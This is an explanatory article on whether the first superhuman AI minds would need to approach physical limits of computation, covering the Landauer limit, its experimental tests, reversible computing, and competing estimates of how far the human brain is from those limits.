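# Would the first superhuman minds have to approach the limits of physics?

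## The question and the three claims inside it

Thinking takes energy, space and time, and the laws of physics set a minimum for each. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how close the human brain comes to these limits. Some argue that the brain is a wasteful computer, so the first machine to outthink humans could still be very far from the limits. Others answer that natural selection has brought the brain close to the best a practical machine of its size and power can do, which would leave the designers of a better mind little to gain from cleverer hardware. Futurists debated a version of this question on mailing lists in the 1990s. The answer affects predictions of how fast AI will improve once it passes the human level, and where the improvement will stop.

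### Superhuman, and as smart as physics allows

An early superhuman mind is the first system that clearly outthinks the best humans across most intellectual work. Older writing calls such a mind "transhuman". Breadth is the hardest part to achieve. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, plays Go better than any human but can do nothing else. Today's general systems can do a much wider range of work. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list recent AI work that includes a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. Even so, they judge current models to be superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

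Definitions of superhuman intelligence differ in how much they require. In an *FAQ* on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, and the forecasters at AI Futures (2025) use nearly the same test. Genewein and colleagues require much more, reserving the term for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky divided transhuman minds into a weak form, ahead of us roughly as Einstein was ahead of the average person, and a strong form, ahead of us as we are ahead of chimpanzees. The weak form matters most to the question of physical limits because it would presumably come first and need the least powerful hardware.

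The most intelligent mind that physics allows is very different. In a mailing-list post of December 2001, *Re: Transhumanist Definitions*, Yudkowsky defined "computronium" as matter turned into a computer of the maximum physically achievable efficiency, and the smartest possible mind would presumably run on a great deal of it. The *Creating Friendly AI* glossary also passes on a suggestion, whose origin Yudkowsky could not recall, that a transhuman mind would have three or four times the computing capacity of a human, and a "Power" would have billions or trillions of times the capacity of Earth's whole population. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the transhuman mind would be about half an order of magnitude above one person, and the Power at least eighteen orders above.

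### Two kinds of limit

A fundamental limit follows from the laws of physics and applies to every machine, while a practical limit applies only to a particular kind of machine. A passenger jet, for example, cruises at about 250 metres a second. Drag climbs steeply near the speed of sound, which is roughly 300 metres a second at cruising altitude, so the practical limit for an ordinary jet is perhaps a fifth above its current speed. The fundamental limit on travel is the speed of light, 300 million metres a second, which is about a million times the jet's speed. Concorde was a different kind of machine with a higher practical limit. It flew at twice the speed of sound but burned far more fuel per passenger.

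Computer chips also have a practical ceiling and a fundamental one. Computation in AI is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points, such as 3.7 × 2.9. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note they call rough, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) put current chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a joule being the energy a one-watt device uses in a second. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that chips of the present kind could improve about 200-fold. The Landauer limit, the physical minimum for the energy needed to erase information, would by their arithmetic permit 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, three million times today's figure. This fundamental ceiling is about four orders of magnitude above the practical one, and no conventional chip can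 operate in the range between them.

Even that upper ceiling applies only to irreversible computing, which erases information as it runs. Adding 3 and 4 and keeping only the 7 is irreversible, because 7 could also have come from 5 and 2. Brains and today's chips compute irreversibly. Reversible computing avoids erasure by keeping enough information to run each step backwards, so it could in principle use less energy than the Landauer limit implies.

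### What a thinking machine can be efficient at

"Efficient" has at least five meanings in this argument. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, which argues that the brain is a near-optimal design, Jacob Cannell distinguishes efficiency in energy, space, speed, circuits and data. He leaves aside the methods of thought that people learn from their culture.

Computation per joule has the most numbers behind it. The natural unit for a brain is the synaptic event, in which one signal crosses the junction between two nerve cells. *More than MACs* (2025) assumes that a brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of these junctions, that each passes a signal 0.7 times a second on average, and that the brain uses 20 watts, which gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic events per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in the same comparison fall below the lower figure, though some that use low-precision 4-bit or 8-bit numbers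 match or exceed it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), also starting from 20 watts, estimates that the human cortex performs 50 to 5,000 trillion FLOP per joule. The two ranges do not overlap, and they use different units. Neuroscientists have not settled how much arithmetic a synaptic event is worth, so any claim about the brain's energy efficiency is uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude. The comparison also depends on what is counted as part of the system, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues for all such comparisons. The brain's 20 watts excludes the heart and lungs, and a chip's power rating excludes the cooling plant.

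Computation per unit of volume is a separate matter. By Cannell's figures, the brain has about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses per litre, or one for every five cubic micrometres. Most of the space in both brains and chips goes to interconnect, the wiring that carries signals between computing elements.

The brain is much slower than a computer at a single step. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a companion page to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second. By its estimate, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if it needed a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike. But billions of neurons work at once, and a fast machine that did one thing at a time would not keep up with them. The statistician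 I. J. Good expected computers to gain a million-fold advantage in pulse rate, but wrote in 1965 (reprinted on organism.earth) that an ultraintelligent machine would probably still have to be "ultraparallel".

A more efficient algorithm reaches the same answer in fewer steps. A reader looking for one name among a million in a printed directory may need a million comparisons if they start at the first page, but only about twenty if they keep halving the remaining pages. The hardware, in this case the reader, is the same for both methods. AI has seen large gains of this sort. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to match a landmark image-recognition system of 2012 has since fallen by a factor of about three each year.

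Finally, data efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Cannell estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on roughly 100 billion words, while an older person has encountered perhaps 10 billion. The second figure assumes five words a second, day and night, for 64 years, so the true gap is wider. But the person also saw and handled the things the words described, so the comparison is loose.

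These measures trade off against one another. Among the best tents on sale, the roomier ones are heavier. If a shopper rules out every tent that is both heavier and more cramped than another, the remaining tents form a Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Thinking machines involve the same kind of tradeoff. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine drawing 10 watts at the brain's own pace would draw something like 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that pace, and both versions could lie on the frontier. The brain's slowness is therefore weak evidence that evolution did a poor job.

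### Claims A, B and C

Arguments about the brain and physics often slide between three claims.

- (A) The brain is far from fundamental limits.
- (B) The brain is far from practical limits.
- (C) A mind can surpass humans without being more efficient than a brain.

For any one measure of efficiency, B implies A, since a practical limit can never lie beyond a fundamental one. A does not imply B, as the passenger jet shows. It flies a million times slower than light but is close to the best that a passenger jet can do. A brain could be in the same position. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts approximately six orders of magnitude between the brain and the Landauer limit, though the extremes of its brain figures give anything from five to seven. Even if that gap is real, it could be that no machine of ordinary wires and switches, at body temperature and small enough to fit in a head, could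 close more than a small part of it, in which case A would be true and B false.

C can hold even if both of the other claims fail, because a large enough energy supply makes up for poor efficiency. Suppose the brain were exactly at the fundamental limit of computation per joule, so that no machine could ever be more efficient. A brain can use only the energy that one body gets from food, while a data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. The data centre could do the computation of 50 million people if it matched the brain's efficiency, and of 50,000 people at a thousandth of that efficiency.

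C does require that extra computation produce better thought, which is open to doubt. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), distinguishes a mind that merely runs faster than ours ("weak superhumanity") from one that thinks better, and asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog-years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to deny that the whole would be superintelligent, even with every member at human level. Both views can be right, because scientists have science to speed up and a dog does not.

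Keeping the claims apart helps avoid some bad arguments. Proving that the brain uses a million times the Landauer minimum would establish A, but it would not show what chips anyone can make. If B is false, a superhuman mind might be expensive to run, but that would not make it impossible. Cannell, for example, denies B but expects that the world's near-future power supply could support up to a trillion brain-scale AI agents.

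### Why forecasters care

The interest in limits comes largely from an argument in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He added the condition, which Vinge quotes, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

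Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the process to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces. If each round of improvement yields less than one further round, progress dies out. If it yields slightly more than one, growth resembles that of the world economy, and if it yields much more, there is an explosion. That number determines how fast the process runs, while the distance to physical limits determines how far it can go. Cannell reasons that if the brain is six orders of magnitude short of practical limits, machines that match it still have about two decades of hardware progress ahead, which an intelligence explosion could compress into much less time. If the brain is already near those limits, little room for improvement remains and the takeoff is slower. The two-decade estimate is based on hardware doubling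 every year. At the 1.5-fold annual gain in computing per dollar that Genewein and colleagues report, six orders of magnitude would take 34 years.

The oldest doubt came from the philosopher Max More, who fully expected human-level AI but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superhuman thinkers. Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. In a 1998 message, *Human AI to superhuman*, he conceded that the human level might mark a universal bottleneck. By 2021, according to Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he was arguing that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from thermodynamic limits. Cannell replies that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine of its power and size can be. Davidson and colleagues, at the research organisation Forethought, look beyond the brain to everything that could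 improve, and find more room in software (about 13 orders of magnitude) than in chips. They warn, however, that progress could slow long before it reached any physical limit. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems count. They also think it unlikely that any superintelligence will escape the limits of physics.

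## What physics requires of any computer

### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A computer has to store its information in something physical, such as the charge on a capacitor or the position of a particle. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must therefore release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. His argument uses only a count of states and the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of a closed system cannot fall on average. Entropy measures how many states a system might be in. For W equally likely states, the entropy is k ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin.

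Take a memory that holds a single bit, as likely to be 0 as 1. It has two possible states and an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, merges the two states into one, and its entropy drops to k ln 1, which is zero. The surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain Q/T of entropy when they absorb heat Q, so Q/T must be at least k ln 2. Multiplying by T gives the Landauer limit:

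Q ≥ kT ln 2

This is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, and 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 310 kelvin, body temperature.

Dividing a machine's power by the minimum energy needed to erase a bit gives the most bits it can erase each second. For 20 watts at body temperature, that is 20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) gives 1.6 × 10²² because it uses a minimum of 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than half the correct value. The formula gives this lower value if one uses the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, so that is probably the source of the error.

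The physicist David Wolpert accepts this kind of calculation as a rough upper limit on how many bits a brain could erase. He expects the true number to be much lower, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020).

A nineteenth-century thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell gives a further reason to trust the limit. He imagined a "demon" that watches the molecules of a gas and opens a tiny door to let only the fast ones through. One side would heat up and the other would cool down, and the temperature difference could drive an engine with no input of work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. But the demon has to record what it sees, and its memory eventually fills up and has to be cleared. The second law would fail if clearing it took no energy, but if it takes at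 least kT ln 2 per bit, the engine makes no net gain.

The formula kT ln 2 assumes that 0 and 1 are equally likely. In general, the minimum heat is T times the drop in entropy. A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has an entropy of only 0.33 k, so a machine designed for such bits could erase them with less than half the usual heat. The two states can also differ in size. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews an experiment in which one state of a bit took up more room than the other, and the average energy needed to erase the bit fell below kT ln 2.

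### Testing the limit

Nobody tested the limit directly until 2012. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes that experiment in full. The experimenters suspended a glass bead two micrometres across in water and trapped it with a laser beam that switched between two spots 10,000 times a second. The bead could sit at either spot, and they called the left one 0 and the right one 1.

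To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the bead's thermal jiggling could carry it over the barrier between the spots. They moved the water sideways, which pushed the bead to the left wherever it had started, and turned the laser back up. They calculated the heat from the bead's recorded path and repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. Slower erasures released less heat. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted kT ln 2, or 0.693 kT.

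The bead sometimes ended on the wrong side, and the 0.72 figure comes only from the successful runs. Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) fixed this weakness with a higher barrier in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. They held a smaller particle in place with electric forces that a computer updated every 10 milliseconds, and measured 0.71 ± 0.03 kT for complete erasure. The limit applies to the average over many runs, and in both experiments some single runs came in below it because random kicks from the water did part of the work.

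Jun and colleagues also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier as before but did not push the particle to one side, so it could end up in either place. The particle had two possible states both before and after the procedure, and the energy required, again extrapolated to a very slow cycle, was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Since handling the particle took almost no energy, the energy used in the earlier runs must have gone into merging the two states.

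The Landauer limit therefore does not apply to operations that keep information. Moving a bit has no such minimum, and neither does flipping it, since a second flip restores the original. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a 2012 experiment in which charge moved across a resistor without losing information, and the energy lost was far less than kT ln 2. Researchers disagree about whether the wires in a practical machine could come close to so small a loss.

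Cooling a computer lowers the limit, which is proportional to temperature, but refrigeration uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports on a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the limit to flip at −269 °C, or about 4 kelvin. That is 2 × 10⁻²² joules, less than a tenth of the limit at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator needs about 71 joules of work to move one joule of heat from something that cold into a warm room. This brings the total to 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is five times the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators need considerably more work.

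### The cost of finishing on time

In Bérut and colleagues' experiment with the bead, the heat above the limit was about 8 kT divided by the duration of the erasure in seconds. Getting within a tenth of kT of the limit would therefore take about 80 seconds per bit, and a computer that ran at that pace would be too slow to be useful.

Other devices are much faster. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, stored a bit in the position of a tiny cantilever, a beam fixed at one end that vibrates about 1,100 times a second in air. The work followed the same pattern of ln 2 plus a term inversely proportional to the erasure's duration, but came within a tenth of kT of the limit in about 40 milliseconds, some 2,000 times faster than the bead. In erasures shorter than about two milliseconds, the beam has no time to shed its heat,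 so it warms up and the minimum work rises from 0.69 kT to 1 kT, plus the work of moving the beam. When the experimenters used a neural network to find better sequences of forces, the work for a one-millisecond erasure fell to a quarter of what a simple sequence needed.

Stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of small systems that change quickly and far from equilibrium, gives a more general formula. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2023), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, present it as a speed limit. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities of each state before and after the operation, and let A be the average number of jumps between states along the way. The extra entropy, in units of k, is at least

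(Σ|p₀ − p₁|)² / 2A

When a machine erases a bit, the probability of a 0 rises from a half to one and the probability of a 1 falls from a half to zero. The sizes of these changes add up to 1, so the extra heat is at least kT/(2A), where A is the average number of times the bit jumps between 0 and 1 during the erasure. The minimum extra heat is 0.005 kT for a hundred jumps and 0.5 kT for one. A designer can get more jumps by allowing more time or by using a device that jumps faster.

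The way engineers organise computers further increases their energy use. A clock makes a chip repeat the same physical process at every tick. A process that wastes no energy on one mix of 0s and 1s will waste some on most others. Because the mix changes during the calculation, some waste is unavoidable until the machine settles into a steady pattern. Erasing bits separately can also waste energy. If two bits always have the same value, the pair has only two possible states instead of four, so a machine could in principle erase both by dissipating kT ln 2 of energy. A chip that erases each bit separately dissipates twice that. Because losses like these dominate in practice, Wolpert and colleagues consider the original Landauer limit almost useless for analysing real computers.

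The extra energy a computer needs to run faster depends on how it is built. *Approaching the Landauer Bound without Slowing Down* (2024) describes theoretical memories in which this extra energy shrinks as the memory gets larger, so a big enough one could approach the limit at a fixed speed. By contrast, *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements of real memory cells that released more heat when they ran more slowly, perhaps because they leak current the whole time. So kT ln 2 is a fundamental limit, but the extra energy needed for speed belongs with the practical limits.

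### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing would escape the Landauer limit by never erasing information, but ordinary chips erase it constantly. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so it turns four possible inputs into two possible outputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) defines the information lost as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of possible inputs to possible outputs, which here is one bit.

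A Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original inputs. With enough spare bits, engineers could build any computation out of reversible gates like this one.

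Each reversible AND needs a blank bit to write on, so a long calculation fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would dissipate the energy that the reversible gates saved. The standard remedy is to copy out the answer and then run the whole calculation backwards, which makes the used bits blank again. This roughly doubles the running time, and the machine needs enough memory to hold all the intermediate results until the reverse run clears them.

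The time and memory a reversible program needs depend on the problem. Demaine and colleagues note that general methods for making any program reversible can square the memory it needs or make its running time grow exponentially. Individual algorithms can often be made reversible with less extra time or memory. One well-known algorithm finds the shortest route between every pair of places on a map. Its reversible version takes about as long as the original, but for a thousand places it needs on the order of a billion units of memory instead of a million. A partly reversible algorithm may be more useful. Demaine and colleagues found one for the same problem, based on a different method, that needs about the same time and memory as the ordinary version and erases about a thousandth as many bits for a thousand places.

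Wolpert doubts that a reversible computer would still save energy once it is reused. In the conversation with Open Philanthropy, Wolpert argued that preparing the machine for its next problem means erasing the old input and the record it kept for undoing its work, which would cancel the savings. Wolpert and colleagues later argued more moderately that a single run might dissipate no energy, but a full cycle, in which a new input overwrites the old one, would dissipate some.

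Running the calculation backwards answers much of Wolpert's objection, because it removes the intermediate results without erasing them. Only the old input and the answer remain to be erased. Suppose a calculation has a million bits of input and output and takes a trillion steps, each of which would normally erase a bit. The reversible version could erase a millionth as many bits. The objection still holds for a short calculation on a large input, since the input makes up most of what a machine would erase anyway.

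Speed is a bigger obstacle. Jun and colleagues found that finishing quickly took almost the same extra energy whether or not they erased anything. By their fitted curves, a 15-second cycle uses about 2.1 kT with erasure and 1.5 kT without, so avoiding erasure saves only about a quarter of the energy. At a hundredth of that speed, it saves about nine-tenths. A reversible computer therefore has to run slowly to save most of the energy, and it then needs more hardware to produce the same output.

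Small reversible chips already exist. Researchers at MIT built reversible processors in the 1990s, and Demaine and colleagues mention AMD processors from 2012 that used 24% less energy by recycling it in their clock circuits. Vaire, a start-up founded in London in 2021, is trying to commercialize the idea. Kahn (2025) reported in *Fortune* in May that the company's first tests indicated many computations could use half as much electricity, though nobody outside Vaire had yet verified this.

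Vaire's test chip, Ice River, has a resonator that recovers some of the electrical energy from each cycle and reuses it in the next. In an August 2025 test, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.41 for a circuit that adds numbers and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 million cycles a second. If these factors are relative to a chip that recovers no energy, they correspond to savings of 29% and 44%.

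The chip's logic is very basic. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told eeNews Europe that the engineers had put most of their effort into the resonator, and that a second chip would focus on the logic. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. Vaire says it has a "deep belief" that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. So far the measured gain is less than tenfold, on simple circuits. This shows that energy recovery works on a chip, but it is little evidence of whether a reversible machine could ever run a large AI system below the Landauer limit.

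### The speed of light and the limits of matter

Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a computer's size limits how quickly its parts can work together. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, treats this as a cap on how fast any intelligent system can respond. Takahashi compares it with the human brain's reaction time of roughly 100 milliseconds, which depends on the brain's size and the speed of its nerves.

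Light crosses 15 centimetres in half a nanosecond, so a signal could go back and forth across a brain-sized machine a billion times a second. Crossing a 300-metre data centre takes a microsecond. Light following the Earth's surface would take 67 milliseconds to reach the opposite side of the planet, which is not much shorter than a human reaction. The speed of light would therefore allow a compact mind to think much faster than people do, but a planet-sized one could not act as a single unit much faster than a person. Takahashi considers whether such a mind could avoid the delay by placing copies of itself wherever it needed to act. The copies could respond quickly to local events, but they would still have to exchange messages to agree on anything.

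Quantum mechanics also limits how fast matter can change from one state to another. In 1962 Hans Bremermann divided the energy equivalent of a kilogram of matter (E = mc²) by Planck's constant, h, and got about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd applied a later theorem that limits a system with energy E to 4E/h distinct states per second. For one kilogram, the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

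No machine now planned comes close to these figures. To reach Lloyd's limit, a computer would have to use its entire mass as energy for computation, and Lloyd's one-kilogram, one-litre example would be hotter than half a billion degrees. A one-gigawatt data centre that gets 10¹³ FLOP per joule, the figure Davidson and colleagues use for current chips, performs 10²² FLOP per second, which is 28 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure for a single kilogram. If the same data centre ran exactly at the Landauer limit at room temperature, it could make 3.5 × 10²⁹ erasures per second, still 21 orders of magnitude short. Any machine that has to run on a power supply and get rid of its heat will be limited by energy long before it reaches these bounds.

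### Measuring intelligence per joule

All these limits apply to bits and operations, but a machine can perform many operations without doing anything intelligent. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, by Koichi Takahashi and Yusuke Hayashi, proposes two measures that come closer to what a mind does. The first, "epiplexity" per joule, is the amount of structure a system learns about its environment for each joule it uses. Learning that falling air pressure precedes rain adds to a system's epiplexity, but memorising random fluctuations in the pressure does not. The second, "empowerment" per joule, measures control. A robot that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has log₂ 8, or three, bits of empowerment, and its score is that number divided by the energy it uses.

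Takahashi and Hayashi take the Landauer limit as the natural ceiling for both measures. At 300 kelvin, one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, so a system could learn at most that many bits per joule. This ceiling holds only if the system reuses its memory and the energy total includes erasing it. With an endless supply of blank memory that took no energy to provide, a machine could use reversible gates to copy in any number of facts while releasing almost no heat, and its score would have no upper limit.

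Their worked example compares two small language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Both were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The larger model predicts text better, so it needs 2.98 bits to encode each token, compared with 3.44 for the smaller one. Over a test text of a billion tokens, that saves 450 million bits. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so it saved about 0.1 bits per extra joule.

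That is more than 21 orders of magnitude below the ceiling, but the size of the gap means little because the saving grows in proportion to the length of the test text, which Takahashi and Hayashi chose. A text a thousand times longer would have given 100 bits per joule for the same two models. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend the measures for comparing systems on a fixed benchmark, where every system processes the same text and its length does not affect the ranking.

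## The argument that the brain is far from physical limits

Yudkowsky argued briefly in a 2008 book chapter, and at greater length in a 2021 essay, that the brain falls far short of what physics allows. If so, a machine could outthink every human and still be much less efficient than the best possible computer.

Other futurists had already expected early thinking machines to run on fairly ordinary hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. In his 1998 essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom reasoned that brain-like computation is highly parallel, so many moderately fast processors would be enough if connected. Neither forecast required hardware near the limits of physics,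 but both treated the brain as the standard to match, a standard Yudkowsky claims is low.

### Slow neurons and expensive synapses

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) concluded that a brain could compute a million times as fast as ours at the same size and temperature, without reversible or quantum computing. By his figures, the fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each synaptic operation releases around 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about five million times the Landauer limit.

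The brain's firing rate and signal speed are uncontroversial. According to Scientific American's *How Nerve Cells Communicate*, a nerve fibre can carry up to several hundred spikes a second but usually carries only a few. The textbook chapter *Neural Communication* puts the fastest nerve signals at a little over 200 miles an hour, three million times slower than electricity in a wire.

The 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary dialogue between Yudkowsky and people who forecast AI from the brain's computing power. In it he makes the stronger claim that a skilled builder could make a mind as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. Much of his case rests on the brain's slowness. Neuroscientists have a "100-step rule" that any task people perform at the speed of perception can involve no more than about 100 steps in a row. The brain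 compensates by having billions of neurons work at once, but this cannot fully replace speed. A machine that takes 1,000 steps in a row can always do the work of 1,000 slower machines that take one step each, but the reverse is not always true.

Suppose a register names the father of each of a million people, and someone wants to trace one line back 1,024 generations. A fast clerk working alone needs 1,024 lookups, each depending on the one before. A million slow clerks, one per person, can finish in ten rounds. Each clerk finds their person's grandfather in the first round and that grandfather's grandfather in the second, and the distance keeps doubling. But together they make ten million lookups. If the brain has to solve many of its problems the way the slow clerks do, a faster machine could do the same work with far fewer operations. Nobody knows how many of the brain's problems are of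 this kind, and a faster clock would not reduce the number of operations for tasks that split into independent parts.

Yudkowsky sees a similar imbalance in precision. Transistors can easily imitate noisy components, but noisy synapses need a lot of duplication to do something exact, such as adding two 16-bit numbers.

His energy argument starts from the thousands of ions that a neuron must pump in and out of each stretch of its fibres before it can fire again. He says the brain's computation uses about half a million times the thermodynamic minimum energy, but does not show how he got the figure.

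The remaining premise is about how long evolution has had to improve each system. Yudkowsky accepts that ATP synthase, the ancient enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to perfect. But neurons are younger than the enzyme, and human-style general reasoning is much younger than neurons. If neurons are still so wasteful, he argues, the newer "software" that runs on them is unlikely to be even 1% efficient. A draft of the 2008 chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006) also places everyone from the village idiot to Einstein within a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. This makes Einstein seem less like a natural ceiling, though a scale that ends at humans can't show how much room there is above them.

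These premises do not all support the same conclusion. The energy figure is evidence for claim A, that the brain is far from fundamental limits. General reasoning evolved recently, which is a reason to expect poor software but not poor synapses, since synapses have existed for hundreds of millions of years. None of the premises establishes claim B, that the brain is far from practical limits, because a reliable signal in warm salt water might require pumping thousands of ions. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell still takes Yudkowsky to be asserting B, because a complaint about ion pumps would be irrelevant if he were comparing the brain with an exotic reversible computer.

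In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list reasons why brains are not near the limits of physical possibility. According to its companion page, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, machines could get near those limits on every item. Even without any improvement in the quality of their thinking, such machines could think much faster than people, go without sleep and food, copy themselves and trade experiences. Some of these advantages have little to do with efficiency. Any computer can copy a file, however much power it wastes, and making a brain more efficient would not let it copy itself. Copying and sharing experience are therefore better evidence for claim C, that a mind can surpass humans without being more efficient than a brain.

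### What counts as one operation

The distance between the brain and the Landauer limit is the brain's power divided by the least power that its computation could need:

ratio = P / (N × b × kT ln 2)

P is the power in watts, N is the number of operations per second, and b is the number of bits each operation erases. At body temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

If the brain uses 10 watts for computing and each of its 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second is one operation that erases one bit, each event takes 10 ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10⁻¹³ joules, about 3 × 10⁷ times the limit. Takahashi puts the brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second on the same 10 watts, which gives 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation and lowers the ratio to about 3 × 10⁵. Yudkowsky's "half a million" is close to this second ratio and corresponds to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation, a tenth of the figure in his 2008 chapter.

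A third calculation puts the brain almost exactly at the limit. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, simulated small clusters of neurons and estimated how many distinct firing patterns such clusters could store. Scaled up to a whole brain, their model gave a storage capacity of up to 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes, from which they derived a maximum of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second. They assumed that each operation erases 128 bits, so the least possible power is

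6.24 × 10¹⁸ × 128 × 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ = 2.37 watts

They compared this with the 3 watts of the brain's power that they assign to computing and communication, and got a ratio of 1.26.

| Operation | Operations per second | Bits erased by each | Power | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic event | 10¹⁴ | 1 | 10 W | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Calculation, as counted by Takahashi | 10¹⁶ | 1 | 10 W | 3 × 10⁵ |
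| 64-bit arithmetic, as counted by Ma and Guo | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 128 | 3 W | 1.26 |

All three rows describe the brain. The power figures differ by a factor of about three, but the estimates of bits erased per second range from 10¹⁴ to 8 × 10²⁰, nearly seven orders of magnitude. Almost all of this gap comes from different assumptions about what counts as an operation and how many bits it erases.

Ma and Guo's count is the hardest to believe. The storage capacity they use is more than 7,000 times the highest earlier estimate they cite and about 900 times their own conservative estimate. Using the conservative estimate and changing nothing else would make the ratio about 1,150. They also treat a ratio close to 1 as a sign that their model is right. But the Landauer limit can only rule out counts that are too high, so a count of 10¹⁴ operations is just as compatible with it.

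Counting synaptic events has a different weakness, since it assumes that each event is worth a single bit. Cannell thinks a synapse does something more like a multiplication, which would need far more energy. Much of his dispute with Yudkowsky is about which description is right.

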